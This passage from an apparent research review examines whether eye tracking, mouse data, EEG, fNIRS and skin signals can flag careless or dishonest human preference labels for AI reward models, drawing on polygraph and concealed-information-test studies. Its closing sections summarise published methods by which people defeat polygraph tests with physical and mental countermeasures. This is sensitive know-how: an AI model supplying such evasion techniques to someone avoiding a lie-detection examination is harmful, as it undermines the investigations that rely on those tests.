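*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a working filter. The researchers recruited 83 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers chose a topic, asked AI models at least three questions about it and judged the answers. The researchers' website recorded mouse position and an estimate of gaze from WebGazer, the webcam program described earlier, about ten times a second.

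The researchers at first admitted only workers with the platform's "master" status, but later also accepted those with an approval rate of 97% and at least 10,000 approved tasks. Each worker's webcam had to pass a calibration test with at least 70% accuracy. After each conversation, the worker wrote a short summary.

For each worker, the researchers then calculated the average share of gaze readings that fell inside the boxes containing the answers, and how far through an answer the worker's gaze got on average. They considered a worker suspect if the first average was below 75% or the second was below 30%. They chose both cutoffs after seeing the data.

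Of the 83 workers, 39 fell below at least one cutoff. The researchers then read the workers' summaries and removed 24 people who had written weak or non-committal ones, which left 59. The description implies that all 24 were among those 39. If so, and if the summaries are a fair test, 24 of the 39 flags were correct, which is a positive predictive value of 62%. The sensitivity is unknown because the paper doesn't report how many of the other 44 workers wrote poor summaries.

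This method screens for careless people and provides little information about individual labels. The 24 removed workers made up 29% of the workforce but had done only 9.4% of the tasks, or five or six each, compared with about twenty for each worker who stayed, so their averages were less reliable. A low score could also come from a bad camera, because WebGazer can place a reader's gaze outside the box when she is reading near its edge. Some careless labels probably got through, because when the researchers sorted the recorded gaze paths into typical patterns, one pattern was of users who barely read the answer.

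Chang and colleagues used the summaries to decide whom to remove, which they could have done without recording anyone's gaze. They don't report whether the removed labels were worse than the others, or whether a reward model improved when trained without them.

The researchers mainly wanted to predict preferences. When answers were shown side by side, reward models given only the text predicted the worker's choice about 55% of the time. Adding gaze and mouse data raised accuracy to 64%. The task was hard because the researchers chose topics that people would have heard of but not know well, and AI models whose answers rarely contained obvious errors. Many of the labels may therefore have been honest mistakes or unsettled preferences, but nobody checked them against an expert's judgment.

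The 64% accuracy is probably too high, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful measurements using all of their data, including the labels on which they later tested the software. With the full set of measurements, accuracy was 61%. Mouse data mattered more than gaze data, since accuracy fell to 61% without the mouse but only to 63% without gaze. The mouse was most informative for long answers, which people had to scroll through. The instructions also encouraged workers to move the mouse to wherever they were looking, so mouse data may be less informative in ordinary use.

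Another result could be taken as evidence that predictions can clean up labels. Chang and colleagues trained eight small language models on preferences and had a different AI model score their answers from 1 to 10. The table shows how much the average score rose with each source of preferences.

| Source of the preferences | Rise in average score |
|---|---|
| The workers' own labels | 0.11 |
| Predictions from text and mouse | 0.35 |
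| Predictions from text and gaze | 0.11 |
| Predictions from text, mouse and gaze | 0.19 |

Predictions from text and mouse data did three times as well as the workers' labels they were meant to predict. The software may have averaged out some of the workers' carelessness. But the comparison isn't fair, because the training method for the predictions also used the confidence of each prediction, which the workers' labels didn't include. Chang and colleagues think this difference explains why the workers' labels did badly. Gaze data didn't contribute to the improvement. Predictions from text and gaze did no better than the workers' labels, and adding gaze to the mouse data roughly halved the gain.

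### Adding brain recordings to a reward model

*Cognitive Feedback* (Harada and Oseki, 2025) tested whether EEG helps a model predict preferences. The researchers used existing EEG recordings made while 12 people read about 400 sentences from film reviews, one at a time, and judged whether each was positive, negative or neutral. They then paired the sentences and counted the positive one as preferred. A language model given only the text picked the preferred sentence 79.3% of the time. Adding the EEG data raised accuracy to 82.9%, while adding random noise instead lowered it to 75.4%.

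The noise test shows that the improvement didn't come simply from giving the model more inputs. Adding noise made the model worse, presumably because it fit chance patterns that didn't hold for new sentences. The best measure of EEG's contribution is therefore the gain of 3.6 percentage points over text alone, not the 7.5-point gap between EEG and noise.

However, the "preferences" came from the sentiment of the sentences, and the participants never compared two AI answers. A reader can recognise a review as positive without liking it. On the warfarin question, the cheerful answer is dangerous, so software that had learned to detect cheerful wording would support the wrong label.

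*VLFEEDBACK-EEG* describes a more realistic test. Researchers recorded EEG from twenty-one people as they judged pairs of answers from AI systems that work with both images and text. The recordings contained some information about which answer people preferred. Real EEG again did better than noise, but this is weak evidence that EEG is useful, because noise can make predictions worse. Adding EEG to existing reward models did not improve them. For a developer who already has a reward model, the EEG therefore had no incremental validity, meaning that it didn't improve on cheaper information.

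EEG recordings can also contain signs of the hand movement. If annotators press one key with the left hand and the other with the right, software could predict the label from the movement rather than the judgment. Its predictions would then match the label even when an annotator pressed the wrong key by mistake. Zhang and colleagues, whose software estimates user satisfaction, checked for this problem by examining when the signal arose and where on the scalp. They concluded that it came from the user's evaluation and not from the movement.

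### Watching an agent make mistakes

In other experiments, researchers recorded the brain activity of people watching a robot or a computer-controlled player, and tested whether software could use it to tell if the robot or player was doing well. These experiments have an advantage over those on text and images, because the researchers knew which moves were bad without relying on the observer's opinion.

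In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded fNIRS, which tracks blood oxygen near the surface of the brain, from 25 people as they watched or steered a robot arm, a lunar lander and the bird in the video game Flappy Bird. When people were only watching, the agent played well at first, then switched to playing badly at a random point. The F1 score for telling good play from bad, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, averaged 0.67.

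The score of 0.67 applies to people whose recordings had already been used to train the software. For new people, the score fell to between 0.44 and 0.54, while random guessing would give 0.50. Training the software further on a fifth of the new person's data raised the score to between 0.52 and 0.57. Even 0.67 may be too high, because the researchers cut the recordings into overlapping stretches of about five to seven seconds. Unless they kept neighbouring stretches together when separating training data from test data, the software trained on near-copies of its test data.

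Having to adjust the software to each person would be a serious obstacle in annotation. A developer would need examples of each annotator's good and bad labels before the software could recognise more of them, and examples of an annotator's lies are hard to collect.

Error-related potentials appear faster than changes in blood oxygen and can be tied to a single event. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, software classified single reactions correctly 70% to 90% of the time for most of the 12 people, but hardly better than chance for some. Late in training, a simulated robot arm that learned from these signals completed its task in 39% of attempts. The arm succeeded in 54% of attempts with a detailed, hand-designed reward, and almost never with one that only rewarded finishing and penalized collisions.

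A program with 80% accuracy can still raise many false alarms or miss every error. If a robot makes a mistake in one move out of five, a program that never reports a mistake is right 80% of the time. A developer would need the sensitivity and specificity separately, but the paper reports only overall accuracy. The EEG recordings also came from an earlier experiment with a real robot, so the 12 people never saw the simulated arm. The software presumably needed information about whether the arm had made a mistake before it could replay a suitable reaction.

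In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) had five people watch an agent play simple grid games, with one move every 1.5 seconds. Software that had learned to recognise error-related potentials in one game could also recognise them in another. The agent learned 2.25 times as fast with this feedback. The researchers report that the brain signal was more accurate than labels people gave the agent's moves deliberately.

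This comparison is the best evidence in these experiments that a bodily signal can be right when a deliberate label is wrong. But the games suited the signal unusually well, because each mistake happened at a definite moment and anyone watching could see it. People also had so little time between moves that they may have pressed keys late or missed moves. An annotator reading about warfarin has no such time pressure, and when she makes an honest mistake, she doesn't notice anything wrong.

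Xu and colleagues also warn that false signals can make training unstable. They designed their learning method to tolerate some false signals, but a system that uses such signals to reject labels can tolerate fewer.

### The label as its own standard

In most of the experiments on text and images, the software's prediction counts as correct when it matches the label, even if the label is wrong. If an annotator prefers answer A but presses the key for B, software that detects her real preference and predicts A is marked wrong. Software with perfect accuracy would reproduce every mistaken, careless or dishonest label, so its predictions could never be used to flag one. An accuracy of 64% or 68% therefore doesn't measure how many bad labels the software could find.

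A defender of these methods could reply that a label deserves suspicion when it contradicts the software's prediction. If slips are random, the software can't learn to predict them, so what it does learn may be closer to people's real preferences than any single label is. Chang and colleagues' strong results from mouse-based predictions are consistent with this argument.

But software this inaccurate contradicts labels mostly because of its own errors. At 64% accuracy, its predictions contradict 36 of every 100 labels. If 10 of those 100 labels were bad and the software contradicted all 10, the other 26 contradictions would still be false alarms. In practice, it would also miss some of the bad labels.

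The reply also depends on the errors being random, but honest mistakes are not random. If most annotators trust the confident answer about ibuprofen, software trained on their labels will learn to predict that answer and will flag the one annotator who knew it was wrong.

The same problem limits what we can conclude from the negative results. In *VLFEEDBACK-EEG*, brain recordings didn't improve predictions of which answer people preferred. The recordings might still reveal a wrong key press, because an error-related potential can occur when either key is pressed by mistake. Likewise, skin conductance might differ between honest and insincere labels even when it is the same for chosen and rejected answers. The researchers didn't test either possibility.

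The experiments with robots and games avoid the circularity because the rules of the task determine which moves were bad. But Xu and colleagues used the brain signal in place of deliberate labels. To use it as a check on those labels, researchers would have to test whether the signal identifies which ones people got wrong.

### The missing experiment

None of these researchers planted bad labels among good ones and then tried to find them. An experiment that did so would start with pairs of answers for which experts had already decided which was better, such as pharmacists for the warfarin question. Both the good and the bad labels would need to include easy and difficult pairs, since otherwise the software could succeed by detecting difficulty instead of bad labels. The experiment would also need to produce each kind of labeling fault separately and confirm it by an independent method.

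| Fault | How to produce it | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Reward speed | Ask the annotator to confirm the choice immediately afterwards |
| Careless label | Pay by the label, with no visible checks | Record the screen and ask what the answers said |
| Honest mistake | Include confident errors that only a specialist would notice | Compare with the experts' verdict and the annotator's stated reasons |
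| Unsettled preference | Include pairs that experts consider equally good | Repeat the pair a week later |
| Insincere label | Pay some annotators to submit wrong labels | Collect their real opinions privately |

Insincere labels need the most care. If a message on the screen tells the annotator to lie about the next pair, the sensor may pick up her reaction to the message rather than to lying. Researchers could instead offer some annotators a secret bonus for every wrong label that gets past a reviewer, and take away part of the bonus when the reviewer catches one. These annotators would choose when to lie and have a reason to worry about being caught. After the session, they would go through the pairs again and say what they had really thought, with a guarantee that they would not be penalized for honesty. Other annotators would label the same pairs sincerely, under the same reviewer.

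Some of the paid annotators should follow a fixed rule, such as always choosing the answer that mentions a certain brand, because a real saboteur could easily do the same.

Bad labels should also be about as rare as they are in real work, or the experiment will overstate the positive predictive value. Someone who lies on every second pair may also soon stop reacting, which would weaken the signal.

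The researchers would develop the software on one group of people, fix the cutoff, and then apply it unchanged to new people and new prompts. This matters because the fNIRS results collapsed with new participants.

The test would also have to be large. To estimate sensitivity to within about 10 percentage points either way, researchers need around 100 bad labels of each kind:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} \approx 0.10$$

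If 2% of labels have a given fault, a study would need 5,000 labels to get 100 faulty ones, or 100 labels from each of 50 people. The real number would be higher because labels from the same person tend to resemble one another. By comparison, Papadopoulos and colleagues collected 1,800 choices from 30 people.

A second program should look for the same bad labels using only the text, response times and mouse movements. The sensor is worth paying for only if it reveals bad labels that this program misses.

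The last step would be to train three reward models: one on all the labels, one with the flagged labels removed, and one with the same number of labels removed at random. The researchers would then compare each model's predictions with the experts' verdicts on new pairs. If removing the flagged labels worked no better than removing random ones, the sensor would be useless as a filter, even if it could predict people's choices well.

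## Laboratory and field tests of lie detection from bodily signals

No one has run that experiment with labels, but psychologists have spent decades running similar ones with lies about crimes. In a typical version, some volunteers steal an object and others don't. All of them deny the theft, and an examiner who doesn't know which ones are lying tests them with a polygraph. These experiments measure how well bodily signals reveal dishonesty when researchers know the truth and design the whole session to detect lies.

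### Accuracy in the 2003 review

The National Research Council found 194 studies of polygraph accuracy, but only 57 met its minimum standards and reported usable numbers. The standards were modest. For example, a study had to include both guilty and innocent people, and whoever scored the recordings couldn't know which was which. Fewer than one in five of the 57 got a good rating for how well their design ruled out other explanations.

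The laboratory studies supplied 52 datasets with 3,099 tests. According to the National Research Council, their median accuracy index was 0.86, and the middle half of the datasets ranged from 0.81 to 0.91. Seven field datasets, taken from the case files of police and polygraph examiners, had a median of 0.89. With only 582 field tests, the difference could easily be due to chance.

An accuracy index of 0.86 doesn't mean that the test classifies 86% of people correctly. Suppose the scores of liars and truthful people follow normal curves of the same width, and the examiner sets the cutoff midway between them. The share of correct results for an accuracy index A is then

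$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(A)}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function. An index of 0.86 gives about 78% correct, and 0.89 gives about 81%.

When the cutoff wrongly flagged about 10% of truthful people, the tests caught between 43% and 100% of liars, depending on the study. The committee found that sample size, study quality and source of funding explained little of this variation. Tests in newer studies were no more accurate than those in older ones.

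The committee concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident work "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least for people with no training in beating them. But it thought the published accuracy figures were almost certainly too high for real investigations. It based this on experience with medical tests, which seldom do as well in general use as in their first trials. Early trials compare clearly sick patients with clearly healthy ones, and skilled staff run them under ideal conditions. Polygraph experiments have similar advantages. The volunteers know exactly what they did, they did it shortly before, and the equipment and examiners are usually better than in ordinary police work.

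Field studies have a different weakness. The examiner has usually seen the evidence and may already suspect the person being tested, which can affect how the examiner runs the test. Having a second examiner score the recording without knowing the case can't remove any effect this had on the recorded signals.

### The confession problem

To measure a test's accuracy in the field, researchers need to know who was guilty, and they often rely on confessions. But whether a suspect confesses depends partly on the test result, because examiners question people who fail, and some of those people confess. A guilty person who passes is less likely to be questioned this way, so researchers may never find out that the test was wrong.

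Suppose a polygraph's verdicts were random, with each suspect equally likely to pass or fail. The police investigate 80 thefts, each with two suspects, one of whom is the thief. The examiner tests one suspect and interrogates him if he fails. If he passes, the examiner tests the other. Half of the thieves who fail confess, and nobody else does.

In 40 cases, the examiner happens to test the thief first. Twenty thieves fail, and ten of them confess. The other twenty pass, and nobody confesses in their cases. In the remaining 40 cases, the examiner tests the innocent suspect first. Twenty fail and deny everything, and those investigations stall. The other twenty pass, so the examiner tests the thief. Ten of these thieves fail, and five of them confess, which clears the innocent suspects in their cases.

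Researchers who later collect the confirmed cases will find fifteen thieves who all failed the test and five innocent people who all passed. The coin toss will appear perfectly accurate, although half of the examiner's 120 results were wrong.

Real investigators also have fingerprints, witnesses and camera footage, so the bias should be smaller than in this example. The National Research Council thought that relying on confessions probably inflates published accuracy figures, but it could not estimate by how much. A developer could create the same bias in annotation by questioning only the annotators whose recordings looked suspicious and counting confessions as hits.

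A field experiment could avoid part of the problem, but the committee found none in the literature. It outlined a possible experiment in which some people take a real test and others take an identical one, except that the examiner sees another person's recordings. If examiners were equally accurate with the wrong person's recordings, their accuracy must have come from something other than the signals.

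### The dispute over 90% accuracy

The comparison question test compares reactions to questions about the crime with reactions to questions about other misconduct. Its supporters say that it is at least 90% accurate. *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021) makes the most thorough recent case for the test. Honts has studied the test since 1980, and Handler works for Converus, which sells lie-detection tests.

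They collected 138 datasets with 11,053 decisions, and 43% of the datasets were too recent for the 2003 review. They included weak studies to check whether the features critics complain about affected the results. Their main measure was the correlation between the truth and the verdict, which an inconclusive verdict lowers less than a wrong one does. The average correlation was 0.69, which they converted to an accuracy index of 0.91.

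Iacono and Ben-Shakhar had rejected the 90% claim two years earlier in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*. They argued that supporters had misrepresented the 2003 review, which found that the test performs better than chance but that its error rate is unknown. Honts and colleagues reply that the critics dismiss laboratory experiments without evidence, and that a calculation in which a worthless test looks accurate is only a thought experiment.

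By the formula above, an index of 0.91 corresponds to about 83% correct, not 91%. Reported accuracy also depends on how researchers count inconclusive results. If a test gives 80 right verdicts, 9 wrong ones and 11 inconclusive ones, its accuracy is 90% when the inconclusive results are excluded and 80% when they are included. The second figure is more useful to a developer, who has to decide what to do with every label.

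Despite their dispute, the two sides report similar accuracy in laboratory experiments. Honts and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.64 for experiments alone, which their method converts to an accuracy index of about 0.88, close to the 0.86 in the 2003 review.

Most of the disagreement concerns field studies, where the correlation rises to 0.76, or an index of about 0.95. Honts and colleagues attribute the rise to motivation, since real suspects have more to lose than volunteers. But the confession problem would also make field studies look better than experiments, and their data can't separate the two explanations because the datasets they classed as having real consequences were essentially the field studies. Among the experiments, offering a reward raised the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.66, which was not statistically significant.

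They also report no sign of publication bias, because small studies with poor results were not missing from the literature. This is reassuring about the experiments, but it can't rule out the confession problem, since a bias shared by most field studies wouldn't cause those small studies to be missing.

The experiments are the better guide for annotation because confessions don't affect them, and their results give an index of about 0.86 to 0.88. Even this accuracy may not add much to what a developer already knows. Honts and colleagues compare the test with the unaided judgment of an interviewer, who is right about 54% of the time. The National Research Council found essentially no evidence on whether the polygraph improves on other methods.

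### Recognition in the laboratory and in Japan

The concealed information test, which checks whether a person recognizes a detail that only someone involved would know, has done slightly better in the laboratory than the comparison question test. In the 2003 review, its median accuracy index was 0.88 across 13 datasets, compared with 0.85 across 37 datasets for the comparison question test, but the difference was not statistically significant.

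Ben-Shakhar reports a larger analysis of 80 laboratory studies with 5,198 participants. The average effect size (d) was 1.55, meaning that the average scores of people who knew the detail and people who didn't were about one and a half standard deviations apart. If the scores are normally distributed, that corresponds to an accuracy index of about 0.86. The effect was larger in studies that staged a mock crime, with a d of 2.1, or an index of about 0.93.

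These studies mostly used skin conductance. A later analysis compared several signals and found an average d of 1.73 for skin conductance and 0.88 for heart rate. The P300, a brain response that appears about 300 milliseconds after a person sees something significant, had the highest d, at 2.55. But one laboratory produced 80% of the P300 studies, so the result needs confirmation from other groups.

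Skin conductance also worked better when examiners asked at least six questions (1.99, against 1.45 with fewer) and when participants had an incentive or instructions to avoid detection (1.89, against 1.45 with little motivation).

Ben-Shakhar found only two field studies, both based on Israeli police cases. In these studies, the test wrongly flagged 2% and 5% of innocent suspects but missed 42% and 20% of guilty ones. He points out that the police used the test poorly. They asked an average of only about two questions and gave the test right after a comparison question test, when suspects' reactions may already have faded.

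Japanese police have far more experience with the test, and they judge each question separately. *The Current and Future Status of the Concealed Information Test* (Matsuda, Nittono and Allen, 2012) describes an analysis of 113 questions put to 38 people. Later investigation confirmed that all 38 recognised the critical details. The researchers counted a hit when a person's response to the critical item differed from their responses to the other items at a lenient statistical threshold that chance alone would reach up to 10% of the time. Skin conductance gave a hit on 52.5% of questions, heart rate on 49.5%, breathing on 38.1% and pulse volume on 26.2%.

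These rates aren't directly comparable with the laboratory results, which usually combine several questions. Japanese examiners also look at all four signals together, and that should help. If the signals were independent and an examiner accepted a hit on any one of them, he would detect recognition on about 89% of questions:

$$1 - (0.475 \times 0.505 \times 0.619 \times 0.738) \approx 0.89$$

But a person who recognised nothing would then produce a false hit on up to 34% of questions, since $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34$. The real false-alarm rate is unknown because the data include no innocent people.

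In this literature, a result for one question and one signal is the closest comparison to checking a single label. Skin conductance failed to detect real suspects' knowledge of a detail almost half the time, even though the examiners were experienced and the suspects certainly knew the detail.

Ben-Shakhar considers this test the only physiological method with a proper scientific basis. Honts and colleagues reply that it is often impractical because police rarely have suitable details to ask about. They calculate that even in Japan, examiners used the test in only about 0.6% of criminal cases in 2018.

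### Eye tracking against the polygraph

An eye tracker works quickly and needs no electrodes, so it would suit annotation better than a polygraph if it were as accurate. Celniak, Słapczyńska and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, tested both methods on the same 39 people, mostly students and staff at a Polish university. Twenty of them carried out a mock theft, in which they took a key from a lecturer's jacket, entered his office and copied exam questions from his email account. The other 19 knew nothing about the theft.

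Everyone then took two concealed information tests in random order. In the polygraph version, participants saw pictures one at a time, for example of the stolen exam and of other documents, and named each aloud. A second examiner, who didn't know who was guilty, scored only the skin conductance. In the eye-tracking version, participants saw four pictures at once for 7.5 seconds, and software learned to recognise the gaze patterns of guilty people, who tended to look longer at the picture from the crime.

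The polygraph correctly classified 30 of 34 people, or 88.2%. The researchers had left out five other recordings for reasons including poor data quality, an examiner who couldn't reach a conclusion, and deliberate movements or deep breathing by the participants. Counting these five as failures lowers the accuracy to 30 of 39, or 77%. A developer should count them that way, since an annotator who spoils her recording leaves her labels unchecked.

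Eye tracking correctly classified all 19 innocent participants and 18 of the 20 guilty ones, for an overall accuracy of 94.9%. Celniak and colleagues report no statistically significant difference between the methods.

The eye-tracking test had an advantage because it covered seven details, each shown three times, while the polygraph test covered four. The researchers acknowledge that showing the pictures together may also have helped, so the result doesn't prove that eye measurements reveal more than skin measurements.

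The 94.9% may also be too high because it comes from the best of several programs. The researchers tried three types of software, each with and without a step that picked out the most useful gaze measurements, and accuracy ranged from 64% to 95%. They rightly tested each program on people it hadn't trained on, but they don't mention testing the best one on a separate group. With 39 people, the best program may have outscored the others partly by luck.

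Contactless methods have disappointed before. The National Research Council describes a 2002 report in *Nature* on cameras that measured facial temperature. Researchers correctly classified 11 of 12 innocent people with the cameras and 8 with the polygraph. But the report covered only some of the participants and didn't explain how the researchers chose them. In an analysis of more of the participants, the cameras had an accuracy index of 0.70, against 0.88 for the polygraph.

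Even if the Polish result holds up, it concerns recognition, and an annotator will recognise both answers whether or not her label is honest.

### Scoring with machine learning

Better software might get more information from the signals polygraphs already record. The 2003 committee expected only modest gains from computer scoring, but it was writing before deep learning. Heo and Hwang (2025), in *Development of a Deep-Learning-Based Computerized Scoring Algorithm*, trained a neural network on polygraph recordings from a mock theft in South Korea, in which volunteers cleaned an office and some stole a ring from a desk drawer. After dropping 13 recordings with too much movement, the researchers had 78 test series, 42 of them deceptive.

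They compared their network with two established scoring programs on the same recordings:

| Program | Right | Wrong | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyScore | 32 | 11 | 35 |
| OSS-3 | 52 | 25 | 1 |
| New neural network | 77 | 0 | 1 |

Each series contained nine question sets, and for each set the software compared the reaction to a question about the ring with the reaction to a comparison question. The network classified about 97% of these sets correctly. If it did this well on new people, it would be a major advance, and useful for annotation because it scores one question at a time.

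But the way Heo and Hwang tested the network could explain much of its success. They divided all 702 question sets into ten parts, then tested the network on each part after training it on the other nine. They don't mention keeping each person's recordings together. If they divided the sets at random, then when the network was tested on a set, it had usually trained on about seven of the other eight from the same series, and all nine had the same correct answer. The network could therefore have learned to recognise a person by, say, the shape of her pulse, and memorised whether she was lying.

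The older programs, by contrast, were tested on people whose recordings had not been used to develop them, and on data from a device that Heo and Hwang had built themselves. Measuring how much the network improves on these programs would require training it on some people and testing it on others. This separation matters even more in annotation, where developers would have thousands of recordings from each annotator and could easily train and test on the same people.

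### Whether the body shows what a person believes

Polygraph examiners ask people about their actions, but a preference label expresses a judgment. The closest parallel to labeling is therefore a pair of 2025 studies on whether bodily signals show that a person believes a claim. In *Detecting Fake News Belief via Skin and Blood Flow Signals*, Nguyen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had 28 students rate 24 statements about climate on a six-point scale from false to true. The students wore an armband that recorded skin conductance and pulse, and the researchers used software to try to predict from these signals whether the students believed each statement.

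The best program used skin conductance and was right 67.83% of the time. A program that always chose the larger of the two groups would have been right almost as often, because 62.15% of the ratings fell into that group. The best program using the pulse was right 62.22% of the time, no better than always choosing the larger group.

On average, the skin conductance program correctly identified 63% of each group, compared with 50% for guessing, so it wasn't just repeating the more common answer. The researchers tested it on people it hadn't trained on, but these were only a fifth of the 28 students, or about six people, who gave about 140 ratings in total. The margin of error on the 67.83% accuracy is therefore about 8 percentage points either way, and probably more because ratings from the same person tend to be alike. The program may be no more accurate than always giving the more common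 answer.

Nguyen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Truth and Trust*, used the same design to test whether the signals show that a statement is true. If they did, sensors might catch an annotator's honest mistakes, because her body would react to a false answer even when she consciously accepted it. The best program told true statements from false ones 65.73% of the time, when slightly more than half of the statements were true. But the students all seem to have judged statements from the same small set, so the program may have learned how people react to particular statements, for example because some were longer or more surprising, rather than how they react to falsehood.

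The researchers also tried to identify both whether a statement was true or false and whether the student believed or rejected it. Accuracy across these four categories fell to 37.06%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The program recognised only about a tenth of the cases in which a student correctly rejected a false statement. An annotator makes the same kind of judgment when she rejects the answer that says ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, and it is one of the judgments a developer would most want to confirm.

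Nguyen and colleagues also review experiments on people who watch others lie, with mixed results. In one, viewers' skin conductance tracked how false a politician's statement was. In another, viewers' finger temperature didn't differ between lies and truths. A third found that people who are good at sensing their own bodily state reacted more to liars but were no better at saying who was lying. This last result somewhat supports the idea that people can respond physically to cues they don't consciously notice. But those cues may come from a liar's face or voice, which an AI system's written answer doesn't have.

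The students in all these belief experiments presumably gave their real opinions, so the results don't show whether a program that predicts honest ratings from skin conductance can also detect dishonest ones. To test that, researchers would have to pay some students to misreport their beliefs, then check whether the signals match the belief or the rating.

### From one verdict per session to hundreds of labels

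Developers applying these results to labels have to allow for several differences between the tests and annotation work. An annotator risks little on a single label, so her stakes are closer to a laboratory volunteer's than to a murder suspect's. This is another reason to prefer the laboratory figures, and perhaps the lower ones among them, since the concealed information test did worse when participants had little motivation to avoid detection. Laboratory volunteers also know that the whole session is meant to catch them, while an annotator may stop thinking about the sensors after her first hour.

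Polygraph examiners investigating a specific incident, such as a missing ring, can ask about it directly. Tests for job applicants and employees instead use general questions about past conduct, and the National Research Council concluded that they were almost certainly less accurate than tests about a specific incident. Two people who have done the same thing may disagree about whether a general question covers it. Preference labels have this problem too. An annotator who slightly preferred answer A but chose B because she thought the client would like it may not know whether her choice was dishonest.

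Annotation does have the advantage that sensors record the annotator while she labels, so her memory has no time to fade. In an experiment that the National Research Council describes, a test based on the P300 correctly classified 25 of 28 people when they had reviewed a list of misdeeds the same day, but only 3 of 8 when they had reviewed it on a different day. But reviewing the list may have helped by making the misdeeds stand out, and an annotator has no such preparation before she judges a pair.

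Repetition is a bigger obstacle. In the comparison question test, a verdict typically combines nine comparisons, from three relevant questions asked three times each. Averaging nine measurements cancels out much of the noise. If the errors are independent, the difference between liars and truthful people is three times as large, in standard deviations, for the whole test as for a single comparison. Honts and colleagues' overall result corresponds to a difference of 1.92 standard deviations, so a single comparison would give 0.64:

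$$A = \Phi\left(\frac{0.64}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.67$$

With a single comparison instead of the full test, the accuracy index would fall from 0.91 to about 0.67, and the share of correct verdicts from 83% to about 63%. These estimates are pessimistic because some errors affect the whole session. For example, a nervous person may react strongly to every question about the crime, and asking more questions doesn't correct for that. If much of the error is of this kind, the index for a single comparison would be higher than 0.67, though still below the full test's 0.91.

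A developer can't recover the lost accuracy by asking about each label nine times. In the Polish experiment, each picture took 21 to 26 seconds so that one skin response could die down before the next began, and a session covering four questions took half an hour. An annotator who makes 300 judgments an hour spends 12 seconds on each, so her response to one pair would overlap with her response to the next. The recording would also contain no comparison items unless the developer added them, which would slow her down further.

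The developer could average the signals across many labels from the same annotator, but the result would only be informative about the annotator, not about any single label. If she favours one company's products in every label, hundreds of weak signals might add up to a clear one, but averaging would hide her dishonest labels if she lies on only one pair in fifty.

The published accuracy figures therefore apply better to a different task, investigating a known incident. Suppose a developer learns that someone has paid an annotator to favour answers that mention a certain painkiller. An examiner could spend an hour asking each annotator about the payment and repeating the questions, as in the experiments. Even if the examiner correctly identified the annotator, the developer would still have to work out which of her several thousand labels she had falsified.

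## Experiments on deliberately defeating the measurements

An annotator secretly paid to favour a painkiller has good reason to prepare for a physiological test, but most published accuracy figures come from people who had not prepared. In a smaller set of experiments, researchers taught people *countermeasures*, which are actions taken to change what the test records, and then measured how well the tests still worked.

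### Coaching liars

A liar can pass a comparison question test by staying calm or by reacting more to the comparison questions. Physical countermeasures produce these reactions through slight pain or muscle tension, and mental ones through demanding or exciting thoughts.

Honts, Raskin and Kircher (1994), in *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of Polygraph Tests*, recruited 120 people for an experiment in which 100 played the guilty role. Eighty of those 100 learned either a physical or a mental countermeasure. The two kinds worked equally well, and about half of the trained people defeated the test. The countermeasures had their strongest effect on the cardiovascular recordings.

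Honts, Amato and Gordon (2001), in *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures Used Against the Comparison Question Test*, explain that the coaching in this and similar experiments imitated what a hostile intelligence service might do for its agents. They cite a 1986 study in which detailed information about the test and possible countermeasures did not help people who received no coaching, which suggests that information alone may not be enough.

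The National Research Council described the coaching as very brief and found no studies of highly motivated people with extensive training. It thought such people might plausibly learn to imitate particular bodily responses, for example through biofeedback, in which a person watches their own recordings and practises changing them. It also warned that most of the evidence came from Honts and his colleagues, and that the volunteers had little at stake. Countermeasures might work better or worse in a real examination.

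The evidence on drugs is weaker. In a 1981 experiment, a tranquilliser made students' concealed knowledge harder to detect, but a 1992 experiment with the same drug and two others found no effect.

### Which bodily signals held up

In the concealed information test, people can likewise deliberately react more to the neutral items. Honts, Devitt and colleagues (1996), in *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of the Concealed Knowledge Test*, ran a mock crime with 40 people and trained some of those who knew the details to use countermeasures. A physical countermeasure made the test less accurate, and a mental one did so to a lesser extent.

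Ben-Shakhar compares this experiment with one that he and Dolev published in the same year. In both, mental countermeasures made skin conductance significantly worse at revealing what people knew, but breathing measures worked as well as before. Police examiners in Japan also record breathing. Matsuda and colleagues argue that this reduces the effect of mental countermeasures, which an examiner can't see.

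*Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test* (Elaad and Zvi, 2019) describes a study in which physical countermeasures weakened skin conductance but mental ones did not. In another study, countermeasures disrupted eye measures, such as blinking and how long people looked at one spot, more than they disrupted skin conductance, heart rate or breathing. This result matters more for annotation than for police work because gaze is the easiest signal to collect from annotators at home.

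In most of these experiments, the researchers told people which items to use a countermeasure on, but Elaad and Zvi let people choose. They gave 161 students the role of a murderer and told 120 of them that they could try to confuse the polygraph by falsely answering "yes" to neutral items as often as they liked. These students did so 14 times on average. Their skin conductance and finger pulse reacted less to the real details than the other 41 students' did, but the accuracy indexes changed little, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The index went from 0.81 to 0.78 for skin conductance, from 0.81 to 0.74 for finger pulse, and from 0.68 to 0.72 for breathing. However, saying "yes" aloud is a mild and obvious countermeasure.

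Breathing was the signal least affected by countermeasures, but it was also the least accurate without them. A developer who relied on it would accept more errors about everyone in order to lose less accuracy on the few who use countermeasures. Breathing may also hold up only against countermeasures that don't target it. It is the one polygraph signal people can easily control, and the participants in the two 1996 experiments were not trying to change it.

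### Brain recordings under countermeasures

Measuring the P300, the brain's response to something significant, has a similar weakness to measuring sweating. If a guilty person gives some of the neutral items a private significance, those items also produce a P300, and the crime detail stands out less.

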